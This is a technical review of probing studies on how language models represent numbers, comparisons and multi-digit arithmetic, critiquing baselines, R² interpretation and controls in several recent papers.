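Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, extended the method of Zhu and colleagues to scientific notation. They built 11,200 questions of the form "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", with one number in each notation, and ran them through seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the last token of each number, a ridge regression predicted the base-2 logarithm of its value. They also tried this on numbers in scientific papers. These are the held-out results for Mistral-7B, at the layer that did best on validation data:

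| Probe trained on | Tested on | R² | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts, both notations | The same | above 0.998 | 2.3% |
| Scientific papers | The same | 0.51 | 19% |
| Synthetic prompts, ordinary notation | Scientific notation | 0.56 | not given |
| Synthetic prompts, scientific notation | Ordinary notation | 0.34 | not given |

Yuchi and colleagues conclude from the failed transfers that probes trained on one kind of data are underdetermined, meaning that many sets of weights fit the data but most don't work elsewhere. They also attribute the 2.3% error to overfitting to very specific prompt formats. They still take the probe trained on both notations, and the one trained on papers, as evidence that the notations share a noisy representation of size.

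The transfers test that claim more directly. With 4,096 weights, a probe trained on both notations can combine a part that works on ordinary numbers with a part that works on scientific ones, even if the model has no common scale, which a probe trained on only one notation can't do. But the drop to 0.56 and 0.34 doesn't rule out a common scale, because R² also penalises a constant offset. A probe could rank every number correctly and still score badly if its predictions were all too high.

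### How digit count reaches 0.98

Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the test numbers are spread evenly over $k$ powers of ten. Their variance is then $k^2/12$. A predictor that knows only how many digits a number has can guess the middle of the right power of ten, for instance $10^{3.5} \approx 3{,}162$ for every four-digit number. Its errors are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, so their mean square is $1/12$, and

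$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1/12}{k^2/12} = 1 - \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

For $k = 5$ this is 0.96. But the error is uniformly distributed between 0 and half an order of magnitude, so the median error is a quarter of an order of magnitude, or a factor of $10^{1/4} \approx 1.8$. For a four-digit number, an error of that size means guessing 3,162 when the true value is about 1,800 or 5,600.

Yuchi and colleagues used equal numbers of pairs for each length from 2 to 9 digits. With $k = 8$, digit count alone gives an R² of about 0.98.

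The same reasoning shows how the range of the targets affects any probe's $R^2$. If the targets span $k$ powers of ten and the root-mean-square error is $s$ powers of ten, then $R^2 = 1 - 12s^2/k^2$. For normally distributed errors, $s = 0.1$ means a median error of about 17%. The same error gives an $R^2$ of 0.998 over eight powers of ten, 0.88 over one, and about −0.3 for numbers within a factor of two of each other.

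A probe could thus have an R² of 0.998 on the synthetic prompts and a median error many times larger than the 2.3% that Yuchi and colleagues measured. The R² of 0.51 on scientific papers is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how widely the numbers in those papers vary. Together with the median error of 19%, it suggests that the probe makes some very large errors, because normally distributed errors would imply that the numbers typically differ from their average by less than 50%, which is implausible. It is also unclear how good a median error of 19% is without the error of a constant guess on the same numbers.

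### Length and leading digits as a baseline

A magnitude probe has to beat a text-only baseline that knows the length of the number and its leading digits. For numbers spread evenly over eight powers of ten, such a baseline would score:

| What the predictor knows | R² | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of digits | 0.984 | 78% |
| Number of digits and first digit | 0.9994 | 7% |
| Number of digits and first two digits | 0.99999 | 0.7% |

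The probe on Mistral-7B has a median error between those in the last two rows. It recovers much more than the number's length, but less than two leading digits would give. A regression could also make such a prediction by combining separate features for length and leading digits, even if no part of the activation represented size itself.

Yuchi and colleagues didn't report a digit-count baseline, a token-identity baseline, a control task or results from an untrained model. Token identity matters especially for scientific notation, because the last token of "5.7 × 10²" is normally the exponent. A probe at that position can get the power of ten just by recognising the token.

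Zhu and colleagues in effect ran a digit-count baseline. In their control task, the probe had to predict a random number with as many digits as the real one. This probe could learn only the number's length, and its squared error was consistently larger than the real probe's. Length also influenced the real probe at the first layer of Llama-2-7B, where the probe gave nearly the same prediction for all numbers of the same length.

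The most informative score would be the median relative error for each digit count, reported alongside the same error for the leading-digit baseline. R² would also be harder to inflate if it were computed within a single digit count, because the numbers would then span only one power of ten.

### Which number is larger?

If the regression recovers the sizes of both numbers, comparing its two predictions should answer the question in the prompt. This works when one number is at least twice the other. Accuracy falls when the numbers are closer, and is no better than chance when they are within about 15% of each other. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a median size of 2.3%, the predictions should rank two numbers 10% apart correctly about 98% of the time. However, the 2.3% is Mistral's result on whole numbers, and this test used numbers with decimals, so the predictions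 here were probably less precise.

Yuchi and colleagues also trained a logistic classifier on the activation at the end of the prompt to predict whether the first number was larger. It did better on close pairs, much better for four of the seven models. They then compared it with the models' own answers, which they obtained by showing one worked example before the question. The last two columns of the table give the models' answers after fine-tuning, with and without an extra training term that rewards the classifier's accuracy:

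| Model | Own answer, one example | Classifier | Own answer, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with classifier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
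| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the models encode which number is larger but can't reliably output the answer. The gap between the first two columns has at least two other possible explanations.

A single example in the prompt understates what the models can do. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number, and when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2 always chose the position that had been correct there. A score near 50% from such a model reflects a copied pattern, not its grasp of numbers. With up to five examples, all the models improved, and the position bias went away for Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2. The format can also matter a lot. In Cacioli's results, a later, instruction-tuned Mistral-7B scored 50% on plain questions such as whether 47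 or 83 is larger when it had to answer "A" or "B", while Yuchi and colleagues report 100% accuracy for comparisons within one notation. But prompting doesn't explain everything, since the small models stayed near chance on numbers within about 7% of each other even with five examples.

Another possibility is that the classifier learned to compare from its 8,000 labels, whereas the model had only one example. Fine-tuning the models on the same 8,000 questions is a fairer test. It raises their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, against 96% for the classifier, and Llama-3.1 overtakes its classifier. This result is consistent with the labels teaching the comparison, but it is equally consistent with the model already being able to compare and only having to learn how to answer.

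The comparison is also easier than it looks. Yuchi and colleagues generated both numbers in a pair with the same number of digits, so the exponents never differ. A rule that compares only the first digits, and guesses when they match, would be right about 92–94% of the time, depending on how the numbers are distributed. Comparing the first two digits would raise this to about 99%. The classifiers' scores, 93.5% to 98.9%, fall almost entirely between these two. A linear classifier could apply such a rule itself if the activation held the leading digits of both numbers in a suitable form.

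Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, caught a model in just this situation. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers and traced the calculation with activation patching. An attention head first copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, so the activation there contains

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ rise or fall with the size of each number. A straight line in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ already separates the pairs in which $y_1$ is larger from the others. Only afterwards do neurons in the next two feed-forward modules carry out the comparison, and write the result to a single new direction. A linear classifier would succeed at both points, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether the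 model has compared the numbers yet.

The best evidence that the models in Yuchi and colleagues' study had compared the two numbers internally comes from the close pairs. They trained another regression at the end of the prompt to predict the logarithm of the ratio of the two numbers. It ranked pairs better than the two separate size predictions did, which may just mean that it helps to train on the ratio directly. But for four models, the classifier at the same position was much more accurate still on close pairs. Yuchi and colleagues presume that these models had already compared the numbers internally. The training objective could also contribute to the difference, because logistic regression puts most weight on pairs near the boundary, while squared error gives no special weight to getting the sign right.

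Yuchi and colleagues also offer the extra training term as evidence that better internal representations cause better answers. Adding it raised average accuracy from 91.61% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.83%, though the abstract describes this 3.22-point gain as one over the base models. The gains were large for Mistral and the two Qwen-based models, negligible for Llama-2, and slightly negative for Llama-3.1. The extra term trains the model towards the same answers a second time, at a layer nine-tenths of the way up, so it might help just by adding supervision. The improvement can't show that the original models used the information the classifier found, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't intervene on activations while the models were answering.

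A model might also represent sizes on a common scale but compare numbers in some other way. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They predicted how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer over the other. Two yes-or-no cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, gave an R² of 0.82, while the two lengths converted to a common unit gave 0.69. For nearly equal lengths, the scores were 0.76 and 0.04. Part of the drop from 0.69 to 0.04 is the range effect again, since the converted lengths hardly differ in those pairs. But the cues still predicted the model's preferences there, and steering the model along directions for the numeral and unit differences shifted its answers more effectively than steering along directions for the converted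 lengths.

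## Three-digit addition and who does the sum

Addition produces a new number, whereas a comparison has only two possible answers. Even so, finding the sum with a probe doesn't by itself show that the model did the addition, because the probe may have done it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for sums in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. They gave it pairs of three-digit numbers that add up to less than 1,000, such as 327 + 471. The model repeats the equation before answering, and they saved the activation at the equals sign. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so the next token is the hundreds digit of the answer, which their probes predict.

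Gemma rarely gets these sums wrong. On 319,972 problems, nearly every possible one, it made 3,329 errors, and all but one of them had a wrong hundreds digit. Sun and colleagues selected 800 problems, 100 for each hundreds digit from 2 to 9 in the model's answers, and balanced them between right and wrong answers. They trained on 560 and tested on the other 240:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy in the last layers | Majority baseline |
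|---|---|---|
| The hundreds digit Gemma is about to write | about 92% | about 12.5% |
| The true hundreds digit | above 90% | about 12.5% |
| Whether Gemma's digit is right | above 90%, at best about 95% | 50% |

The first row is unsurprising, because Gemma's output layer is itself a linear classifier on the last activation and recovers the model's own answer every time. A trained probe gets only 92%, which shows how much accuracy it can lose by learning from 560 examples.

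In the second row, Gemma is wrong on half of the problems, so a probe that copied its answer would score 50% on the true digit. To reach 90% overall, a probe has to be right on at least 80% of the problems that Gemma got wrong. Either the activation contains the correct answer even when Gemma writes a different one, or the probe computes the sum itself from the two operands encoded there.

### Adding with a weighted sum

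Suppose the activation contains the operands $a$ and $b$ along two directions $u$ and $v$:

$$h = a\,u + b\,v + \text{other features}.$$

The model has not yet added the numbers. If $u$ and $v$ are linearly independent, some weight vector $w$ satisfies $w^\top u = w^\top v = 1$. If $w$ is also perpendicular to the other features, the probe's output is exactly $w^\top h = a + b$. This works for every pair of numbers, so testing on held-out pairs can't reveal that the probe is doing the addition. A probe with different weights could compute $a - b$ from the same features.

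The hundreds digit is no safer. Let $s = (a+b)/100$, and let a classifier give each digit $k$ the score

$$z_k = k\,s - \frac{k(k+1)}{2}.$$

Going from $k-1$ to $k$ changes the score by $s - k$, so the score is highest at the largest $k$ that doesn't exceed $s$, which is the hundreds digit. Each score is a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ plus an offset, so a logistic probe can compute it. A weighted sum with a threshold can also detect carries. For example, the units column carries when its two digits add up to at least 10.

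A product isn't a weighted sum of its factors, but a weighted sum comes close. If $a$ and $b$ are independent with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$ab = \mu a + \mu b - \mu^2 + (a-\mu)(b-\mu).$$

The last term is uncorrelated with $a$ and $b$, so the best linear fit misses it and captures everything else:

$$R^2 = \frac{2\mu^2\sigma^2}{2\mu^2\sigma^2 + \sigma^4} = \frac{2\mu^2}{2\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

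For whole numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, $\mu = 49.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 833.25$, which gives an R² of 0.85. A probe for products could reach that score without any multiplication taking place.

By contrast, knowing only one operand's units digit leaves all ten units digits of $a+b$ equally likely. If each operand digit is coded as ten yes-or-no inputs, one per possible value (a *one-hot* code), a least-squares fit on these inputs explains none of the variance in the sum's units digit.

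A linear *classifier* on the same inputs can still get 75% of answers right, compared with 10% for guessing. The two units digits have a total between 0 and 18, and the classifier can assign one answer to each total from 5 to 14, which covers 75 of the 100 digit pairs. Ordinary training wouldn't find these weights if all pairs were equally common, because cross-entropy is then lowest when the classifier gives every answer a probability of 0.1. With a small or uneven sample, the result is harder to predict.

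| Target | What a linear rule can get from the operands alone |
|---|---|
| $a+b$, or its hundreds digit | Exact |
| Whether a column carries | Exact |
| $a \times b$, operands 0–99 | R² = 0.85 |
| Units digit of $a+b$ | R² = 0, but a classifier can reach at least 75% |

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) points out that every intermediate value in such a calculation is a function of the operand digits. A study therefore needs an *operand-only baseline*, the same kind of probe trained on the input numbers instead of activations. The best possible operand-only score for the hundreds digit is 100%, so no probe score on this digit alone could show that Gemma had added the numbers.

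Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, ran such a baseline on Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its input through the same layers up to four times. The questions had the form "What is 247 plus 580?". At the end of the prompt, a probe on the model recovered the units digit of the sum 71% of the time, compared with 10% for a probe on the one-hot operand digits. The model had therefore combined the operands in some way. But in a second study, which scored the digits modulo 5, the difference $a-b$ was easier to decode than the sum (46 points above its baseline, compared with 37 for the sum), although the questions never asked for a difference.

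Merin concludes that the activation holds a generic mixture of the two numbers, from which a probe can extract many functions. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes could decode even random functions of two operands 99–100% of the time just before the model wrote its result. So beating the operand-only baseline shows that the model has combined its inputs, but not that it has added them.

### Operands at layer 5, results near the end

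Sun and colleagues tested whether their probes were doing the arithmetic themselves. Probes with one hidden layer decoded each operand digit at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy. They argue that if probes could add the operands they decode, the sum should also be decodable at layer 5. But accuracy on the sum's true digits becomes high only in the deeper layers.

This rules out a probe that can add the operands however they are represented, but not one that needs them in a convenient form, which later layers might provide. For example, a layer could turn ten separate digit patterns into a graded scale for size without adding the operands, and the probe could then add two such scales with a weighted sum.

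The small training set makes this more plausible. The hundreds and tens digits of the two operands can combine in 3,240 ways, and 560 examples cover at most 17% of them. A probe could easily learn to recognise single digits from that many examples and still fail to learn addition. Errors in reading the digits would also affect its sums. If those errors are independent, all four digits would be right only about 82% of the time at the accuracies measured.

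Interventions on other models suggest a further problem with the layer-5 comparison. *All for One* (2025) blocked input-specific computation in the early layers and let information reach the last token only in a few middle layers. The models still did mental arithmetic with high accuracy, and the meaningful computation happened late and only at the last token. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also found that swapping the output of specific attention modules sharply raised the probability of another problem's answer. If Gemma works similarly, it may not use the operand digits found at layer 5, but operands that arrive later, closer to where the sum becomes decodable. The rise in accuracy could then reflect the arrival of the operands, the addition, or both.

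A less prominent experiment in the same study is more convincing. Sun and colleagues mixed 800 subtractions with 800 additions, and the probes did about as well as before. A logistic probe applies the same weights to every problem, so if the activation merely held $a$, $b$ and the operation sign as separate features, the probe could not add $b$ in one problem and subtract it in the next. The model must therefore have already combined the second number with the operation, or computed the result.

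Sun and colleagues say the evidence doesn't fully justify claiming that the model cleanly represents the correct answer. They prefer the view that probes refine partial, noisy information about it. In a simple version of this, the model could be giving a wrong digit slightly more probability than the right one. It would be useful to know how often the right digit ranked second in the model's output, which can be checked without a probe.

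### A regression that found nothing

Sun and colleagues also tried a linear regression with a single output, which they rounded to the nearest digit. Its accuracy was low at every layer, including those where the other probes passed 90%. On free-form reasoning text, it predicted the model's next digit 3% of the time at its best layer, compared with 87% for logistic regression. A researcher who had used only this regression might have concluded that Gemma's activations don't contain the answer.

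The difference lies in the shape that each probe assumes. The regression needs the digits in order along a line. Logistic regression gives every digit its own weights, so the order doesn't matter. The circular probe computes two weighted sums, treats them as a point in a plane, and converts its angle into a digit:

$$\hat y = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}(w_1^\top h,\; w_2^\top h).$$

The probe did about as well as logistic regression while using far fewer weights, which suggests that the digits lie roughly on a circle in the last layers.

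Rounding can also make the regression look worse than it is. If the digits are spread evenly from 2 to 9 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the regression has an R² of 0.81 but rounds to the right digit only 38% of the time. A regression can therefore estimate size well and still have low accuracy, as it did for Zhu and colleagues.

The regression's failure is also evidence about whether the model or the probe does the addition. If the activation held $a$ and $b$ in the simple form $a\,u + b\,v$, the regression should have succeeded, because $(a+b)/100 - 0.5$ is always within half a digit of the right answer. If the circular probe's two weighted sums depended only on $a+b$, and did so linearly, all points would fall on a straight line. A line spans at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, but the digits 2 to 9 need more than 200, so the circular probe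 could not have succeeded this way. Both results are evidence against the simplest explanation in which the activation holds only the operands. They don't rule out operands stored in a circular or digit-by-digit code, and with so few examples the regression may have failed simply because its fit was noisy.

Work on number representations has had the same problem. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík et al., 2025) compared probe shapes at every layer of six models. A sine-and-cosine probe recovered numbers almost perfectly, and Kadlčík and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had strongly underestimated how precisely models represent numbers. They treat a probe's accuracy as a lower bound on that precision.

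Even a probe of a suitable form can miss information in a model's activations if differences between questions obscure it. Merin made ten versions of each word problem, identical except for one digit, and subtracted the average activation of the ten from each version's activation. A linear probe on the remaining differences identified the digit at the end of the prompt 79–88% of the time on average in three models, and 92–97% in a fourth. The same type of probe on ordinary activations identified it 12–27% of the time, and no more than 52% even after training on 45,000 questions.

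### Predicting the model's mistakes

The third result, that probes can detect whether Gemma's digit is right, needs its own baseline. Each problem has a fixed prompt, so if the model always picks its most probable token, the operands fully determine its mistakes. A probe could predict these mistakes by identifying hard problems, without comparing the model's answer to the correct one.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found that a simple property of the operands goes a long way towards predicting errors. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and calculated, for each column, a *carry potential*

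$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j},$$

where $r_j$ is the total of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. The correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. The model's errors pile up where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues explain this by supposing that the model estimates $\Phi$ with normally distributed noise and then rounds down. The best fit had a noise level of 0.05 and an R² of 0.80. With that much noise, the chance of a wrong carry is 34% at $\Phi = 1.02$ and practically zero at 1.5.

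Multiplication shows a similar tendency. *Close enough?* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-2B makes fewer mistakes on products without carries, and that accuracy generally falls as the number of carries grows.

The equivalent baseline for Gemma would predict errors from the operands alone, for example from how close $a+b$ is to a multiple of 100. Sun and colleagues compared their detectors with the 50% majority baseline, so it is unclear how much the detectors add to such a predictor. Without retraining, the detectors were also about 85% accurate on steps of the form "a+b=c" in a model's solutions to word problems. They therefore don't depend on one prompt template, but sums that are hard in isolation may well be hard in word problems too.

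Wen and colleagues trained probes for the same three labels on Qwen3-4B's last layer. Logistic regression predicted the model's digit with 98.8% accuracy, the true digit with 94.9%, and whether the model was right with 82.4%. The model itself got about 86% of digits right, so a probe that copied its output would score about 86% on the true digit. The 94.9% is therefore much less impressive than Gemma's 90%, for which the baseline is 50%.

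The balanced test set also makes the detectors look better at flagging errors than they would be in practice. Gemma gets only about 1% of ordinary sums wrong, so even if a detector correctly classified 95% of both correct and incorrect answers, only about one in six of the answers it flagged would actually be wrong.

### Carries and sums by layer 19

Other researchers have used the layer at which a quantity becomes decodable to work out the order of the calculation. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained logistic probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, on the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 123+456 = ":

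| What the probe predicts | Where accuracy levels off near its maximum | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a given column carries | Layer 19 | 1,000 per column |
| The exact sum, within a range such as 500–509 | Layer 19 | 4,000 per range |
| Each digit of a three-digit sum | After layer 28 | 1,000 |

Yan also applied the model's output layer to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the *logit lens*. The correct sum first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31. Yan infers from this that the model first recognises the type of expression, then works out carries and sums, then represents the digits of the result, and finally prepares the output.

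The evidence for the second step is weak because the operand-only argument applies to both labels. A linear rule can detect a carry from the operand digits and sort sums into the ten classes from 500 to 509. Near-perfect accuracy at layer 19 could mean that the model has calculated the carries and sums by then, or that the layer represents both operands in a form the probe can use.

The units digit is a better sign that the model has combined the operands, since a typical linear probe can't decode it from the separate operand digits. It becomes reliably decodable only in the last few layers, when the model is preparing its answer. The gap between layers 19 and 28 may partly reflect the amount of training data. The probes for exact sums had 320 training examples per class, while those for digits had about 80, and a probe with fewer examples may need a clearer signal.

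Yan also took the hundreds-digit probe, which was trained only on additions, and tested it on other operations. Its accuracy peaked above 80% on multiplication and at 60–70% on subtraction, according to the results section (the discussion section gives about 90% for both). A probe that had learned to add the operands would fail on products, so this is good evidence that in the late layers the probe reads the model's answer instead of calculating one.

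Yan states that probes and the logit lens are correlational and don't prove that the model uses the decoded features or follows a carrying procedure.

### The same quantity at the wrong position

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined probes with an intervention. They gave the model sequences of 29 numbers. The steps from one number to the next are irregular, mostly between −9 and 9, and start to repeat partway through. To predict the thirtieth number, the model has to find the matching step in the first half and add it to the last number.

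The model's predictions had a mean absolute error of 4.27. Repeating the last number would give an error of about 5, the average size of a step. The R² of 0.9958 is high mainly because the sequences start at very different values.

Chowdhury and colleagues used linear regression probes to predict two quantities. The size of the step to be reused was decodable at token 27, where that step ends, with an R² above 0.8 from about layer 7. The last number was decodable at token 57, most accurately in the early layers. As a control, they swapped the positions, trying to predict the step from token 57 and the last number from token 27. The probe for the step had a negative R² at token 57, so they concluded that the information is stored at a specific position.

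A wrong-position control is a good test of whether a quantity is decodable everywhere in a prompt, but it can't show that the model calculated the quantity. A step is the difference between two neighbouring numbers, so if the activation at token 27 contains both numbers, a probe can get the step by subtracting them there, and the probe would still fail at token 57.

The negative R² is also weaker evidence than it seems. The regressions had no penalty on large weights, and 4,500 training examples for 4,096 inputs. If the best possible linear rule explains a share $\rho$ of the variance, and the inputs are normally distributed, a regression fitted to $n$ examples with $d$ inputs has a held-out score of about

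$$R^2 \approx 1 - (1-\rho)\,\frac{n-1}{n-d-1}.$$

The fraction here is about 11, so R² is negative unless $\rho$ exceeds roughly 91%. Token 57 could therefore contain considerable linear information about the step. A ridge penalty would make the control much more sensitive. By the same formula, the score above 0.8 at token 27 implies that a linear rule could explain more than 98% of the variance there.

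It is also unclear which control the researchers ran. The text describes exchanging positions, but the figure caption describes shuffling the labels. The poor result for the last number fits shuffling better. The number at token 27 normally differs from the last number by at most a few tens, so if the sequences start anywhere between 0 and 999, a probe that decodes the number at token 27 should predict the last number quite well.

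To test whether the model uses the step encoded in its activations, Chowdhury and colleagues ran it on a sequence that consists only of 100s, which has no steps to reuse. They replaced the activation at one token, from a chosen layer onwards, with the one from a normal sequence. They also copied the signals that determine where the final token attends. When they patched token 27 from layer 14 or later, the model became much more likely to write 100 plus the step from the normal sequence. That number continues neither sequence correctly, so the model must have taken the step from the patched activation and added it to 100.

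This is much stronger evidence of arithmetic than the probe's score, though it comes from 100 sequences that the model had predicted exactly. The patch replaced the whole activation at token 27, including any copies of the two neighbouring numbers. The result therefore shows that the model uses what is stored there, but the model could have stored the finished step or worked it out later from the two numbers.

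## Two-digit arithmetic and the four claims behind one score

Patching a whole activation can show that a model uses something stored there, but not which quantity it uses. A multiplication involves digits, partial products and carries that largely determine one another, so a probe trained on one can score well by detecting another. Kumar and colleagues tried to separate such quantities in two-digit arithmetic. They split what a high probe score seems to show into four claims: that a quantity is decodable, that the activations form a particular shape as it varies, that the shape belongs to this quantity rather than a related one, and that the model's output depends on it.

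The study examined GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B at five layers each, at the equals sign that ends the prompt. The operands ranged from 0 to 99. Requiring the answer to be a single token left all 10,000 additions but only 3,023 multiplications. The analysis included only problems that the model got right.

The unit of analysis is a *cell*, which is one quantity in one model at one layer under one of three treatments of the activations. Kumar and colleagues left the activations unchanged, removed the direction that the output layer uses for the answer, or rescaled them all to the same length. With 108 quantities across the two tasks, each treatment has 1,620 cells.

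### What 3 × 7 determines

Their running example is 23 × 17 = 391. The written method starts with the units column:

| Quantity | Value | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Units digits of the operands | 3 and 7 | The operands |
| Units partial product | 21 | The two units digits |
| Units carry | 2 | The partial product |
| Last digit of the answer | 1 | The partial product |

The tens column then adds 2 × 7, 3 × 1 and the carry to get 19, which gives the digit 9 and a new carry of 1. The hundreds column adds 2 × 1 and that carry to get 3.

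The carry and the last digit together also determine the partial product, and each alone narrows it down. If the last digit is 1, the partial product can only be 1, 21 or 81. If the carry is 2, the partial product can only be 20, 21, 24, 25, 27 or 28. The carry is always 0 when either units digit is 0 or 1, so a single operand digit is sometimes enough to determine it.

### A test on group means

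To test whether the last digit is decodable, Kumar and colleagues sort the problems into ten groups by last digit, so 23 × 17 joins all the other problems whose answers end in 1. For each value $v$ they compute the group's mean activation $\mu_v$, subtract the overall mean $\bar\mu$, and weight the result by group size:

$$C_v = \sqrt{N_v/N}\,(\mu_v - \bar\mu)^\top .$$

A singular value decomposition of the stacked rows finds the directions along which the group means differ most. Means also differ by chance, so the researchers shuffle the values among the problems 1,000 times and repeat the calculation. Starting with the strongest direction, they keep each one whose singular value exceeds the 99th percentile of its shuffled counterparts, and stop at the first that doesn't. The directions they keep form the *probe subspace*. A quantity counts as decodable if this subspace has at least one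 dimension.

With unchanged activations, 1,445 of the 1,620 cells (89%) were decodable. Another 155 were excluded before the permutation test because fewer than two values had at least 30 correctly answered problems. Of the 1,465 cells tested, 98.6% passed and only 20 failed.

Calling a quantity "decodable" here is a much weaker claim than reporting held-out accuracy above a baseline. Suppose a quantity has two equally common values, there are 8,000 problems, and the noise is the same in all 4,096 dimensions. If the two group means are 0.4 standard deviations apart, the test will usually detect the difference, but a classifier using the direction between the means would be right only 58% of the time. Kumar and colleagues also measured held-out accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, but that accuracy doesn't affect whether they call a quantity decodable.

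Kumar and colleagues then compared the probe subspaces of different quantities. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of pairs overlapped more than chance. These percentages are weak evidence of heavy sharing because the criterion is easy to meet. In 4,096 dimensions, two random subspaces of nine dimensions, the median size, are almost perpendicular, so their rule counts two subspaces of this size as overlapping if even one pair of directions is within about 74 degrees. Quantities that determine one another will often meet this criterion. The overlap still matters for interventions, because changing one quantity's subspace will usually disturb others.

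### Circles, ribbons and tori

The next step is to find out how the activations are arranged inside the probe subspace. Each candidate shape is a set of features $\phi(v)$ of the quantity's value. Kumar and colleagues model the coordinates $z$ of a problem as a weighted combination of these features plus noise:

$$z = W^\top \phi(v) + \epsilon .$$

For a circle, the features are $\cos(2\pi v/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi v/T)$. With a period $T$ of 10, the digit 9 lies next to 0. A helix adds a feature that grows with the value. A ribbon is a helix whose radius also changes with the value, and a torus combines two circles with different periods. The baseline is a cubic polynomial, which can fit a smooth trend but doesn't repeat.

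Richer shapes always fit at least as well as the simpler ones they contain. To compare them fairly, Kumar and colleagues average the likelihood of the data over all possible weights $W$ instead of using only the best ones. A flexible shape spreads its probability over many possible arrangements, so it scores worse than a simpler one unless the flexibility improves the fit enough to compensate. They count a shape as found only if it makes the data at least about 150 times as probable as the baseline does, a lead of 5 *nats* (natural-log units).

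The ribbon scored highest in 1,208 of 1,457 cells and the torus in 230. These two shapes have the most features, and the ribbon includes the circle and the simple helix as special cases. Averaging over weights penalizes extra features, but with thousands of arithmetic problems, even a slight but consistent departure from a helix outweighs that penalty. For the main quantities, the median lead over the baseline was 10,866 nats in the best-supported cells, so the threshold of 5 hardly mattered there.

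The candidates also included only a single-period helix, not the four-period helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark had fitted to GPT-J. The results are good evidence that a circle or a single-period helix is too simple, but weaker evidence that the models represent numbers as ribbons.

### Owned and inherited shapes

Kumar and colleagues call a shape *owned* if it belongs to the quantity they probed for, and *inherited* if it comes from a related one. Before the experiments, they listed the related quantities for 46 of the 108. For the last digit of a product, the list contains both operands, their units digits, the partial product, the column sum and the carry. They combine the probe subspaces of everything on the list into one basis $R$, project it out of the activations, and compute the coordinates again:

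$$z^{\perp} = B^\top (I - RR^\top)(x - \bar\mu),$$

where $x$ is an activation and $B$ the basis of the quantity's own probe subspace. They refit the shapes and compare the lead over the baseline before and after, $g$ and $g^\perp$. If the lead grows, the shape is owned. If it shrinks or stays the same, the shape is inherited. Of 1,330 shapes, pooled over the three treatments, 253 (19%) were owned.

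For the last digit, this result follows from the arithmetic. Answers ending in 1 come from partial products of 1, 21 and 81, so their mean activation is a weighted average of the means for those products:

$$\mu_{\text{last digit }1} = \frac{N_{1}\,\mu_{1} + N_{21}\,\mu_{21} + N_{81}\,\mu_{81}}{N_1+N_{21}+N_{81}} .$$

The same is true of the other nine digits. Differences between the digit means therefore lie in the space spanned by differences between the partial-product means, so projecting out that space removes them. Kumar and colleagues point out that an inherited verdict is therefore expected, and all 30 cells for this digit got one.

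The verdict would be the same if the model had calculated the last digit and stored it in a direction of its own. The partial product determines the digit, so the partial-product means would differ along that direction too, and the projection would remove it. A verdict of "inherited" therefore doesn't imply that the model has no separate representation of the digit. The rule is also strict, since a shape whose lead fell from 10,000 nats to 9,000 would count as inherited even though the evidence for it would still be overwhelming.

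The owned share differs greatly between kinds of quantity:

| Kind of quantity | Shapes tested | Owned |
|---|---|---|
| Larger operand, smaller operand, differences | 252 | 43% |
| Sum of the two operands | 10 | 30% |
| Column sums including the incoming carry | 180 | 27% |
| Column sums without it | 151 | 20% |
| Operands | 124 | 20% |
| Operand digits | 298 | 11% |
| Partial products | 98 | 5% |
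| Answer digits | 129 | 0% |
| Carries | 88 | 0% |

Kumar and colleagues think this pattern reflects the direction of the arithmetic, since quantities that go into a column can have shapes of their own, while the digits and carries that come out never do. But many of the zeros follow from the averaging argument, and the highest share belongs to quantities such as the larger operand, which the written methods don't need.

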